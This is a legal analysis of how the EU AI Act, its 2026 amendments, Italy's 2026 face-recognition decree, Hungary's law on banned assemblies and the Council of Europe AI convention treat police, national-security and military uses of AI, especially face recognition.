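The exemption for first identifications is probably the most important entry in the table. It lets a detective with a camera image of an unknown burglar search the police database for a match without authorisation. Identifying an unknown suspect must be one of the most common reasons for a search. The authorisation rule also covers only searches for people suspected or convicted of an offence, so a search for a missing person does not need authorisation.

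The police still may not search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a specific missing person. They also may not take an adverse decision based on the output alone. Parliament's 2023 text went much further. According to García Majado, it would have banned these searches unless a judge had approved them in advance and they concerned a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

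Police could try to avoid the stricter rules on live identification by recording a crowd and searching the footage shortly afterwards. The definition of live identification therefore includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", but it does not say how long such a delay can be. A search after ten minutes is almost certainly live and one after two days almost certainly is not, but a court would have to decide the cases in between.

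For someone at the festival, the two regimes differ less than they appear to in the table, because searching all the footage for one man still means measuring every face in it. Officers must act quickly on a live alert, which is a good reason for extra care, but that does not make the recorded search less intrusive.

### Duties that bind the police less

The EU's bans do not cover most police AI. Tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend, for example, count as high-risk. When using them, the police have the same basic duties as other public bodies, with some relaxations.

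The registration rules are the clearest example of the EU AI Act requiring less disclosure from police than from other public bodies. A welfare office that uses a high-risk system to decide on benefits must enter it in a public EU database, with a summary of its impact assessment. A police force leaves out the summary and registers its system in a closed section that only the Commission and the national authorities supervising police AI can see. The supplier's entry for a police system also omits the description of the system's data and operating logic. The police send the full impact assessment to the regulator, but the Act does not require anyone to publish it. A journalist who wants to read one has to rely on national freedom of information law, which often has exemptions for police.

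Normally a supplier must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Under Article 46 a regulator may allow a system into service while this conformity check is still under way, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health. In an urgent case the police may start using the system without permission and request it during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the results. The regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, and it is hard to see how it could reach that conclusion quickly about a system that no one has finished checking.

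The Act normally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system before anyone acts on it. If a member state considers this requirement disproportionate, its law may also waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

Article 50 contains the Act's transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Each has an exemption for fighting crime:

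- People must be told when they are talking to a machine, unless the law authorises the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.
- Suppliers must mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a way that software can detect, unless the law authorises the system for those same purposes.
- Anyone using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.
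- Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the law authorises its use against crime.

These exemptions depend on whether the law authorises the use and do not mention the police, so a bank or security company with legal authority to detect fraud could also rely on them.

There is a good case for exempting some police chatbots from the duty to disclose that they are machines. An undercover chatbot that revealed this to a suspected child abuser would be useless, and human undercover officers have always lied about who they are. But the exemption covers only disclosure, and the ban on harmful manipulation has no police exception. A police chatbot could therefore break Article 5 if it used deceptive techniques to push a vulnerable suspect into a crime he would not otherwise have committed, and the pressure caused significant harm.

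### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Their most important change for the police is a delay, and they left the three exceptions for live identification and the transparency exemptions as they were.

The conditions for retrospective identification are among the postponed high-risk duties, so a police force whose search software is in service before December 2027 has until August 2030 to meet them, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. The extra time also covers later copies, because under the preamble to the amendments a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before December 2027 may go on selling identical ones. A force could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and search recorded footage until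 August 2030 without the authorisation that Article 26(10) requires. Until then, the main limit in EU law is the strict necessity test in the Law Enforcement Directive.

The delay also makes it unclear whether police who scan crowds live must already write an impact assessment. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, makes the assessment a condition of authorisation, but the legislators postponed Article 27, which contains the detailed rules for it, along with the other high-risk duties. The better reading is that police must still write an assessment, because the condition is part of the ban and the legislators did not postpone the ban. Otherwise, one of the main safeguards would have lapsed for nearly three years without any statement to that effect.

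Two smaller changes concern paperwork. Police may now complete parts of the impact assessment by referring to the assessment they already make under data protection law. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the police if necessary. They can still ask the police directly where other laws allow it. The new procedure is a sensible way to avoid duplicate requests, but it will hinder these bodies if the market surveillance authority is slow to answer.

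The amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, and it took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The part of the ban that protects identifiable people from sexual deepfakes does not exempt any state body. A detective may not use an AI tool to make a sexual deepfake of a suspect, or of a real woman whose face he wants to use as bait in an undercover operation. He could use a picture of a colleague who had freely and explicitly agreed, or of someone who does not exist, because this part covers only identifiable people. Ordinary forensic work does not need an exception. Improving the contrast or brightness of a seized image does not count as manipulation, provided it does not expose more of the person's body or change the nature of the sexual activity shown.

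The half of the ban that covers child abuse material does have an exception, though the article does not name the police. It applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning the person had a lawful reason to make the material. The preamble gives the examples of authorities generating it to conduct criminal proceedings or to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and of testing whether an AI system complies with the ban. Whether police may use the exception therefore depends on the powers each country gives them. Article 5 does not require a judge's approval, an impact assessment or a report to a regulator for this exception, although it requires all three for scanning a crowd.

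Intelligence services and armed forces can fall outside the Act entirely. For example, the Act would not apply if an intelligence service made a sexual deepfake of a foreign official to blackmail him, exclusively for national security. The limits would have to come from criminal law and human rights law.

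## The exceptions in use in Italy and Hungary

Italy has set out a detailed police procedure for using the AI Act's exceptions for live identification. The government approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026, approved a changed version on 4 August and published it in September. *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026), a critical article, notes that Italy was the first country in Europe to adopt such a procedure. In 2025 Hungary's parliament extended police face recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned demonstration. None of the Act's exceptions covers these offences.

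Italian police had wanted the power for years. In 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected to the live version of SARI, the Interior Ministry's face recognition system, because no law gave it a sufficient basis. Parliament then imposed a moratorium on face recognition in public places. In early 2026 it extended the moratorium until 31 December 2027, according to the digital rights network Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026). The moratorium allows police to use face recognition against crime if the Garante approves, so it does not necessarily block the decree.

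### Two routes to a live scan

The June draft, reproduced in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), created two procedures for the same technology. Article 8 covers preventing threats and searching for missing people and victims. A new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure covers suspects, fugitives and, when a criminal case is already open, victims.

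| Condition | AI Act | Italy, Article 8 | Italy, Article 359-ter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Left to national law | A police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of a central police service | The public prosecutor |
| Who authorises | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | The chief prosecutor in the district capital | The judge for preliminary investigations |
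| Longest authorisation | What is strictly necessary, with no figure | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Urgent start | Request within 24 hours, no deadline for the answer | Notice to the prosecutor first, if only by word of mouth; request within 24 hours; answer within the next 24 | On the prosecutor's order, or by police officers alone if they cannot wait; a judge answers within 72 hours of the start |
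| After a refusal | Stop, and delete everything | Stop and delete, except material lawfully acquired "on another legal basis" | Delete, unless the material is itself the physical evidence of a crime |
| Notice to regulators | Each use | To the Garante, after a delay of up to six months if secrecy requires it | The same |

Italy kept the purposes that the EU allows. For threats, Article 8 refers back to the AI Act, so the police still need a specific and imminent danger to life or a genuine terrorist threat. The Italian rules are stricter in one respect, because a prosecutor must decide within 24 hours of receiving an urgent request. Police who start scanning before they have permission will know within 48 hours whether it was granted.

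The time limit is weaker than it looks. The June draft let the prosecutor extend an authorisation by fifteen days at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, describing the August version, refers to "a further fifteen days", which may mean a single extension. At the rate of the London deployment at Bishops Bridge Road, about 4,100 faces an hour, a camera running ten hours a day would process some 615,000 faces in the first fifteen days, counting many commuters more than once. One extension would double that, and unlimited extensions would allow permanent use at a railway station under an exception meant for an event. The prosecutor must give reasons for each extension, but the police need only show that the original conditions persist.

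The rule on databases is better. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), the police may compare faces only with a database they have built for that one operation, and must delete it when the authorisation expires. They may draw on existing police archives or lawfully obtained footage, but may not use databases fed with images gathered in bulk online. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists the absence of permanent biometric archives among the decree's main safeguards. Italian supporters of the technology, including il Giornale in another article, point to London's results, but those depend on a standing watchlist that Italian police could not lawfully use. The London figures are therefore poor evidence of what the Italian decree will achieve.

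The two procedures also overlap. The police may search for a kidnapped child, as a victim, under Article 8 with a prosecutor's permission. But a kidnapping almost always leads to a criminal case, and Article 359-ter then lets the prosecutor ask a judge to authorise the same search with the same cameras. Under the draft, Article 8 applies without prejudice to the other procedure, which does not settle which one the police must use. The same problem arises with terrorism, since preparing an attack is usually a crime in itself. When both procedures are available, a police chief has an obvious reason to prefer Article 8, because it does not require a judge's approval.

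### Whether a prosecutor is independent enough

Having a prosecutor give permission was the most disputed point in Article 8. The objection, according to Il Post, is that a judge usually gives this kind of permission elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in the 2021 *Prokuratuur* case, holding that an Estonian prosecutor could not authorise police access to telephone traffic and location data. Gialuz (2026), a professor of criminal procedure at the University of Genoa who gave evidence to the Chamber of Deputies on 23 July, concludes from that judgment and a 2022 ruling in an Irish case that whoever reviews the request must not take part in the investigation and must be neutral between the parties. A prosecutor who directs the inquiry and will later bring the charges meets neither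 condition.

The government still has a respectable argument that prosecutors qualify. The AI Act asks for "a judicial authority", and *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a guide by the consultancy noze, points out that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. In its rulings on the European arrest warrant, the Court has accepted prosecutors as a judicial authority when, as in Italy, the executive cannot give them instructions. The telephone cases also concerned a different law. And Article 8 is for prevention, so there may be no investigation for the prosecutor to direct when the request is made.

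Gialuz agrees that EU law does not strictly require a judge under Article 8, though he would prefer one. He also worries that prosecutors would be ruling on requests from the police chiefs they rely on for investigators. He proposes giving the decision to the president of the court in the district capital, since Italy has no judge who specialises in preventive surveillance.

His concession may be too generous. Article 8 sends requests to the prosecutor's office in the district capital, which in Italy prosecutes terrorism, human trafficking and kidnapping for ransom. If a scan finds a man the police fear is about to plant a bomb, the office that authorised it will probably prosecute him, and will then no longer be neutral. Article 8 would probably survive a challenge based on the wording of the AI Act, but the outcome is much less certain under the Court's data access rulings, which rest on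 the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Under the judge's route, police officers may switch on the cameras in an emergency before even the prosecutor has decided. Gialuz considers this compatible with the AI Act but possibly unconstitutional in Italy, because officers have no such power to tap a telephone, however urgent the case. They cannot even obtain a list of someone's calls on their own initiative, though doing so intrudes far less than scanning a crowd.

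### What happens to faces scanned without permission

Article 8(8) of the Italian decree repeats the AI Act's duty to delete the data after a refusal and adds an exception for material "lawfully obtained on another legal basis".

On an innocent reading, the clause lets police keep footage from ordinary security cameras already in a square, which they were entitled to record even if face recognition was refused. On a looser reading, they could also keep images from the unauthorised scan itself if a general provision of police data law permits storage. The decree forbids using the results in either case, so the clause matters mainly for the images rather than the matches, though the images are enough to run a search again.

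The Garante raised this in Opinion 531 of 14 July, which approved the draft on conditions. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the authority wanted the law itself to set out when police may keep such data, and that it warned of a "substantial weakening" of the safeguards in Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, Italy's version of the Law Enforcement Directive. The government responded by adding a reference to Decree 51, but the Garante had asked for a list of the cases in which police may keep the data, which this reference does not provide.

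### Seven days of faces at the stadium gate

Article 10, on recorded images, caused the larger dispute. The June draft let the police add face recognition to existing video surveillance wherever public order required it. The software could identify only people who were already suspects, and only after a crime had been committed or attempted. To make that possible, the system would collect everyone's data in advance.

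At a football match it would have worked like this:

1. A camera at the gate captures each spectator's face, and the software extracts the biometric data, the measurements that make one face comparable with another.
2. A scanner reads the ticket and adds the holder's name and seat number.
3. The system stores both in a local database for seven days and then deletes them automatically.
4. If there is a fight, police take an image of a suspect from the stadium footage and compare it with the database, which returns a name and a seat.

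For a crowd of 40,000, this means keeping 40,000 named records of people who have done nothing wrong, in case one of them later does. The draft covered "places or events" with public order needs, not only stadiums. Gialuz thought this phrase could include stations and squares during demonstrations, and he warned that collection at a place, unlike at an event, might never stop.

According to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026), the government argued that collection and recognition are separate stages and that biometric processing takes place only after an offence. The June text did not support this argument. It provided for the "automated processing" of biometric data from people's faces as they entered, and under EU data protection law, collecting and storing such data already counts as processing it. Article 10 is not live identification, because nobody would compare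 the faces until a crime occurred, but the intrusion began when people entered.

According to noze, the Garante objected mainly that measuring everyone present does not fit Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which allows targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of an offence. It also found the definition of the places too broad and asked for an explicit statement that analysis could take place only after a crime. The hearing memorandum *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) went further and urged parliament to demand that Article 10 be removed. The lawyer Micozzi (2026), in *Relazione per l'audizione*, told deputies that the draft did not fully meet the criteria parliament had set when it delegated the task to the government.

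Gialuz also found that the AI Act waives authorisation for first identifications only when the police cannot yet name the suspect, whereas Article 10 waived it for people who were "already" suspects. If detectives think they know who committed a robbery and want to check whether he was at the scene, they are adding evidence against a known person, and the Act requires authorisation for that.

The government made two changes in August. Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition* reports that police must now ask the prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of activating the software, while the Act would allow 48. noze, citing press accounts, reports that the cameras now only collect images, without biometric processing beforehand. The police may run recognition only after a confirmed offence, and may not enlarge a database with material they collect later.

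The second change makes the government's two-stage argument largely true, because a photograph is not biometric data until software has measured it. But it protects the crowd less than it may seem to, because after a fight the software must measure every face in the database to find the right one, and few large games pass without some offence. The first change fills the gap in the procedure and leaves the prosecutor in charge, but his position is weaker here than under Article 8 because a crime has taken place and his office is investigating it. Gialuz thinks a judge is necessary in this case, and the *Prokuratuur* reasoning applies almost word for word.

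The EU has postponed Article 26(10), so a breach of it would have few consequences for now. The ban on untargeted scraping has had less attention, but it already applies fully to the police, and it covers footage from security cameras as well as the internet. A system that automatically captures the face of everyone at a gate for police to search later is uncomfortably close to untargeted scraping. The government could reply that photographing ticket holders at one entrance for seven days is not scraping, and the limit on enlarging the database helps its case. Storing images instead of measurements helps less, because the ban concerns facial images.

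### From the July warning to the October start

By late July, opposition parties had protested against the decree outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", and a Commission spokesperson had publicly reminded Italy of the ban on live identification. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, announced an urgent question asking what the Commission would do about the decree.

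Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) presents the August changes as following that warning, and adds that the decree had also divided the governing parties. The warning may have helped, but the Garante had asked for the most important change two weeks earlier and parliamentary committees were asking for others, so it is hard to credit Brussels with much of the result. Cimmarusti reports that the government kept the prosecutor in the text, although the Chamber's committee on EU policies had proposed the broader word "magistrate", which in Italy covers judges as well. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said when announcing the approval that control would be divided between prosecutors and judges, but did not explain how.

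Publication then slipped by more than a month, and Il Sole 24 Ore names the unresolved deletion clause as one reported cause. The decree appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It permits live identification with authorisation from the "judicial authority", a phrase broad enough to cover both routes. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news site's summary of the published decree, confirms that police may link face images to ticket data at certain places and events, use recognition only after a crime, and keep the data for seven days. The summary refers to images, which fits the August change. Anyone who has to rely on the decree should check the Gazette for the exact wording of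 the fifteen-day extension and of the deletion clause in Article 8, because small differences there affect how much the police may do.

McConvey's report that Italy had switched on live face recognition is dated 1 October, the day the decree came into force, so it is better evidence that the police now have the legal power to use the technology than that they are using it. Under the June draft, the Interior Ministry still had to set minimum standards of accuracy, arrange checks for bias and decide what technical information must accompany each request. It had no deadline for this, but for the Article 10 systems it had three months, which would end on 30 December 2026 if the published decree kept that period. The draft also ruled out new public spending on the Article 10 systems and let stadium owners and event organisers install the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge, so how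 far these systems spread may depend on which clubs are willing to pay.

A spokesperson's remark has no legal force. The Commission's formal tool against a national law is the infringement procedure, which begins with a letter to the government and can end in the Court of Justice. The AI Act gives the Commission a chance to review rules on live identification by requiring countries to notify it within 30 days of adopting them, which for Italy meant by about 9 October. The Garante supervises police systems day to day. It approved the draft with conditions, only some of which were met.

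### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary's government, by contrast, did not try to fit within the exceptions. In March 2025 parliament prohibited assemblies that breach a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. Anyone who attends a banned assembly risks a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The same package allowed police to use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence. The police send an image to a state forensic institute, which compares it with photographs the state already holds.

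Live identification of people at a march would plainly be illegal, because attending a march is not one of the Act's listed offences. Hungary therefore has to argue that police compare the pictures afterwards, and whether that defence works depends on how quickly they get the names. If officers send pictures from a march and receive names while it is still going on, the Act's clause on "limited short delays" should bring the search within the ban. If the names arrive a week later, the search is retrospective identification, and for now the main EU limit on it is the strict necessity test.

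The delay is less of a defence under human rights law. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case Gialuz cites, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to identify a man who had protested alone and peacefully on the Moscow underground. His offence was also minor. Identifying a Pride marcher to fine her €500 seems no more necessary in a democratic society.

The law failed its first large test, mostly for reasons unrelated to EU enforcement. The police banned Budapest Pride, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event, and well over 100,000 people marched on 28 June 2025. In July the police announced that they would not pursue the participants. Before the march, the Commission had said it was examining the law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had publicly asked the Hungarian authorities to let the event go ahead.

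The Commission had already taken Hungary to court over the 2021 law, and in June 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the law breaches EU law. That case concerns the ground for banning Pride marches, not the use of face recognition. A judgment against Hungary would remove the reason for scanning the marches, but a separate provision lets police use face recognition for petty offences. That power would still cover other petty offences until parliament repealed it or a court struck it down.

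## What still applies when a treaty leaves out security and defence

If Hungarian police identify a marcher from a photograph, the marcher can currently expect more help from the European Convention on Human Rights than from the AI Act. Human rights law matters even more when an AI law excludes an activity entirely, as the first binding international treaty on AI does with national security and defence.

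The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its court in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part in negotiating the treaty.

The AI convention consists mostly of general principles, such as transparency, equality and privacy, and each party chooses the laws that put them into effect. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems, ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and give people a way to complain. The convention does not ban any use of AI, and Article 16 only requires a party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy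 or the rule of law. A state that relies on the exclusions therefore avoids duties to assess and explain its systems, but does not avoid any bans.

### What Article 3 covers

Article 3 of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted sets the scope:

- Public authorities must follow the convention, and so must private firms acting on their behalf.
- For other private firms, each party must "address risks and impacts". It declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.
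- A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" they respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.
- Research on systems that are not yet available is outside the convention, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
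- "Matters relating to national defence" are outside it without any condition.

The security clause covers any activity "related to" national security, whereas the AI Act's exclusion requires an exclusively military, defence or security purpose. But the clause has a proviso about human rights law, which the Act's exclusion lacks. The clause is also optional, so a government could apply the convention to its intelligence services.

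Under the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the national security exemption applies only in so far as an activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system is still covered when someone uses it for anything else. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests "are not at stake".

That last qualification is a weak point, because the government initially decides what is at stake and the treaty does not define national security. The EU's Court of Justice has defined the term narrowly, but its definition does not bind Canada or Japan. The drafters also noted that their report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

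Parties must report on how they apply the convention to public bodies and private firms, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly who reviewed the draft, pointed out that this duty does not cover the security exclusion (Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*). Other parties may therefore never learn how often a government relies on the exclusion.

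### How the exclusion widened in the negotiations

| Text | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023, prepared by the committee's chair | No exclusion | Excluded |
| July 2023, prepared by the chair after a first reading | No exclusion; limits on the principles only where existing law already allowed them | Treated in the same way |
| December 2023, after a second reading | Four competing options | Proposed exclusion |
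| May 2024, final | Parties need not apply the convention | Excluded |

The first two texts are the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) and the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The chair wrote the scope articles in both and marked the one in the July working draft as not yet discussed, so neither text proves that governments had once accepted a stricter treaty.

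The December draft, also from the Council of Europe (2023), is better evidence of what governments were considering. Three of its four options covered only "essential" national security interests, a word the final text dropped. Two options exempted security activities "if" they complied with international law. Under that wording, a government that broke human rights law would arguably lose the exemption, and the AI convention would apply. The final text instead uses "with the understanding that", which makes this much harder to argue.

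Another option, which Ævarsdóttir built on, would have let a party "restrict" particular provisions where necessary to protect essential security interests. Suppose an intelligence service buys software that rates airline passengers as possible terrorists. Under a restriction clause, it would have to assess the software's risks and keep records, unless it could justify leaving out a particular step. The final clause does not require it to do either.

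Ævarsdóttir attended the committee's plenary meetings but not its drafting group, which only potential parties could join. She reported that this group settled the compromises on scope at the last stage, too late for meaningful debate. Her own committee then proposed replacing both exclusions with the restriction clause, extended to defence. Neither proposal appears in the final treaty.

### Who has joined

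By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends (Council of Europe). The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so three member states and one other signatory still had to ratify. The convention therefore could not take effect before February 2027 and does not yet bind anyone as a treaty in force.

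Three signatories had filed declarations about private firms. Norway will apply the principles to them directly, the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

None of the EU's 27 member states had signed separately, so the treaty will apply to countries such as France and Italy through the EU, within the EU's powers. In a proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission noted that the treaty and the AI Act both leave out national security. The EU's ratification therefore adds no obligations for a French intelligence service.

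### What the Strasbourg court can still examine

Every member of the Council of Europe must still follow the European Convention on Human Rights in security matters. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied it against the use of face recognition. In August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of another activist. Police found pictures of him on social media, worked out who he was and arrested him in the underground some days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

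The Strasbourg judges first had to decide whether police had used face recognition. The case file did not mention it, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. Glukhin argued that police had matched the pictures to his name and then used live cameras to find him. The court accepted this because police had identified him quickly and the government neither offered another explanation nor clearly denied using the technology.

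The judges then doubted whether Russian law was good enough to justify the interference, since it did not limit the situations in which police could use the technology or the people they could target. Finally, they found that the measure was not necessary in a democratic society, because the protest was peaceful and the offence minor. They concluded that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression, and added that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification.

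The judgment did little for people in Russia, which had ceased to be a party to the human rights convention in September 2022, ten months before the ruling. It does not directly bind any other state, though the court will apply the same reasoning to the remaining parties. The ruling came nearly four years after the arrest, whereas a risk assessment of the kind the AI convention requires should happen before anyone switches on the cameras.

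Russia had defended its conduct as the prevention of crime, so *Glukhin* does not establish what an intelligence service may do. The court gives governments more discretion when they invoke national security, but it still reviews their actions. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to find threats. It required an independent body to authorise the interception at the outset and independent supervision afterwards, and it found the British system inadequate.

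A complaint can sometimes go ahead even when the surveillance is secret. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let a man challenge secret telephone tapping without proof that his own calls had been tapped, because the law could affect any user and gave people no effective way to find out. Someone who suspects that an intelligence service has scanned her face could rely on similar reasoning.

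A party in this system therefore still needs a clear legal basis for a security use of AI, a proportionate reason and some independent control, but it can skip the advance paperwork, and the person affected has to bring the case.

### What remains for the United States

The United States signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature but has never been subject to the Strasbourg court. The proviso in the security clause refers to "applicable" international law, so it adds no human rights obligations that a party had not already accepted.

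For the US, the main such obligation comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. When the US ratified it in 1992, it declared that the Covenant's main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. The US has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee, and it has long maintained that the Covenant does not protect people outside its territory.

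Suppose a Norwegian and an American intelligence service each scan a railway station in their own country with the same software. A Norwegian traveller can go to her national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. An American traveller has a claim under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, but she may never get a judge to consider it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications, which was hard to prove because the surveillance was secret. In *Zakharov*, by contrast, the Strasbourg court let the applicant bring his case partly because the surveillance was secret.

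Other signatories outside the Strasbourg system have accepted more international oversight than the US has. Canada and Uruguay both allow individual complaints under the Covenant, and Uruguay has also accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

### Whether the exclusion was the price of a wider treaty

Critics object more to the form of the exemption than to giving security services some latitude. ECNL argued in a 2023 paper that human rights treaties allow states to restrict rights on national security grounds, within limits set by law, but never allow a blanket exception. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made the same point when the talks ended in March 2024. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also calls the clause a "blanket exemption", but it quotes the clause as covering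 "national interests" without the word "security", which makes it sound wider than it is.

Ævarsdóttir made a further argument that does not work against the AI Act, because EU governments can say they never gave the Union power over national security. The Council of Europe has no such limit, and its court has ruled on security surveillance for decades. The Council's modernised data protection treaty also covers processing for national security, with exceptions, so its governments already knew how to write a restriction.

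The defence exclusion has a firmer basis, because the Council's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit. Ævarsdóttir replied that armed forces can still violate human rights, and that the human rights convention covers them when they do.

An umbrella body for non-governmental organisations at the Council argued that governments had nothing to fear from applying the AI convention to security work, because it creates no new rights and only adapts existing ones to AI. But if the treaty adds no rights, people lose none when a government invokes the exclusion, which weakens the complaint against it. They do lose procedures, such as documentation, a complaints body and an assessment before use. Those matter most where people cannot see what the state is doing, so the critics are still right that the exclusion leaves people worse off.

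Negotiators defended the exclusion by arguing that a treaty meant for the whole world had to suit states with very different laws. Ævarsdóttir accepted this as a reason for general wording, and SecurityWeek described such exemptions as necessary to satisfy many signatories. Campaigners wrote to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, that if American law was the obstacle, the US could take an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards. The final treaty did not allow this because it permits only one reservation, which concerns federal states, but the negotiators could have added another.

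The compromise brought signatures from five of the eleven non-member states in the talks, but none had ratified by late October 2026. A stricter treaty might have attracted even fewer, though nobody can test that. The US was not the only party that benefited from the exclusion. EU governments had fought for a similar one in the AI Act a few months earlier, so it would probably have had strong support in Europe even if the US had stayed out of the talks.

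### The law that governs military AI

Neither the AI Act nor the AI convention regulates the software an army uses to choose its targets. The convention's explanatory report notes that international law still covers national defence, and most of that law is much older than AI.

If an army uses software that searches drone footage and recommends buildings to strike, its commanders are still bound by international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war. They may attack only military objectives, and must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including checking the target. These rules are the same whether a person or software recommended the target. Human rights law can apply as well.

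The laws of war mainly regulate what commanders do and leave software design to the armies that buy it. They do not set a maximum error rate, and an army need not publish the error rate of its software. An officer who approves one of the software's recommendations every twenty seconds may well fail in his duty to take precautions, but an outsider would struggle to prove it without the army's records.

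A weapons review comes closer to a check before use. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, and although the United States is not, its armed forces review new weapons under their own policy.

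The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has three gaps that matter for AI. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result or tell other governments that a review took place. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, although it could count as a means or method of warfare. Retraining a system on new data can change how it behaves, but Article 36 does not specify when a state must then repeat the review.

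### What states have agreed about military AI

Governments have discussed newer rules in several forums, mostly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. None of these discussions has produced a treaty that is in force.

| Forum or text | What it contains | Binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Possible elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons | Not unless states adopt a protocol, and then only for those that ratify it | The expert group's mandate ran to the review conference of November 2026 |
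| UN General Assembly resolutions | Calls for action on autonomous weapons and, since 2024, on military AI in general | No | Large majorities have backed them, but Russia has voted against |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy | Legal reviews, training, testing and a way to switch systems off | No | More than 50 states have endorsed it since the US launched it in 2023, without China or Russia |
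| Summits on responsible AI in the military domain | General principles for the use of military AI | No | At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries backed the final text |

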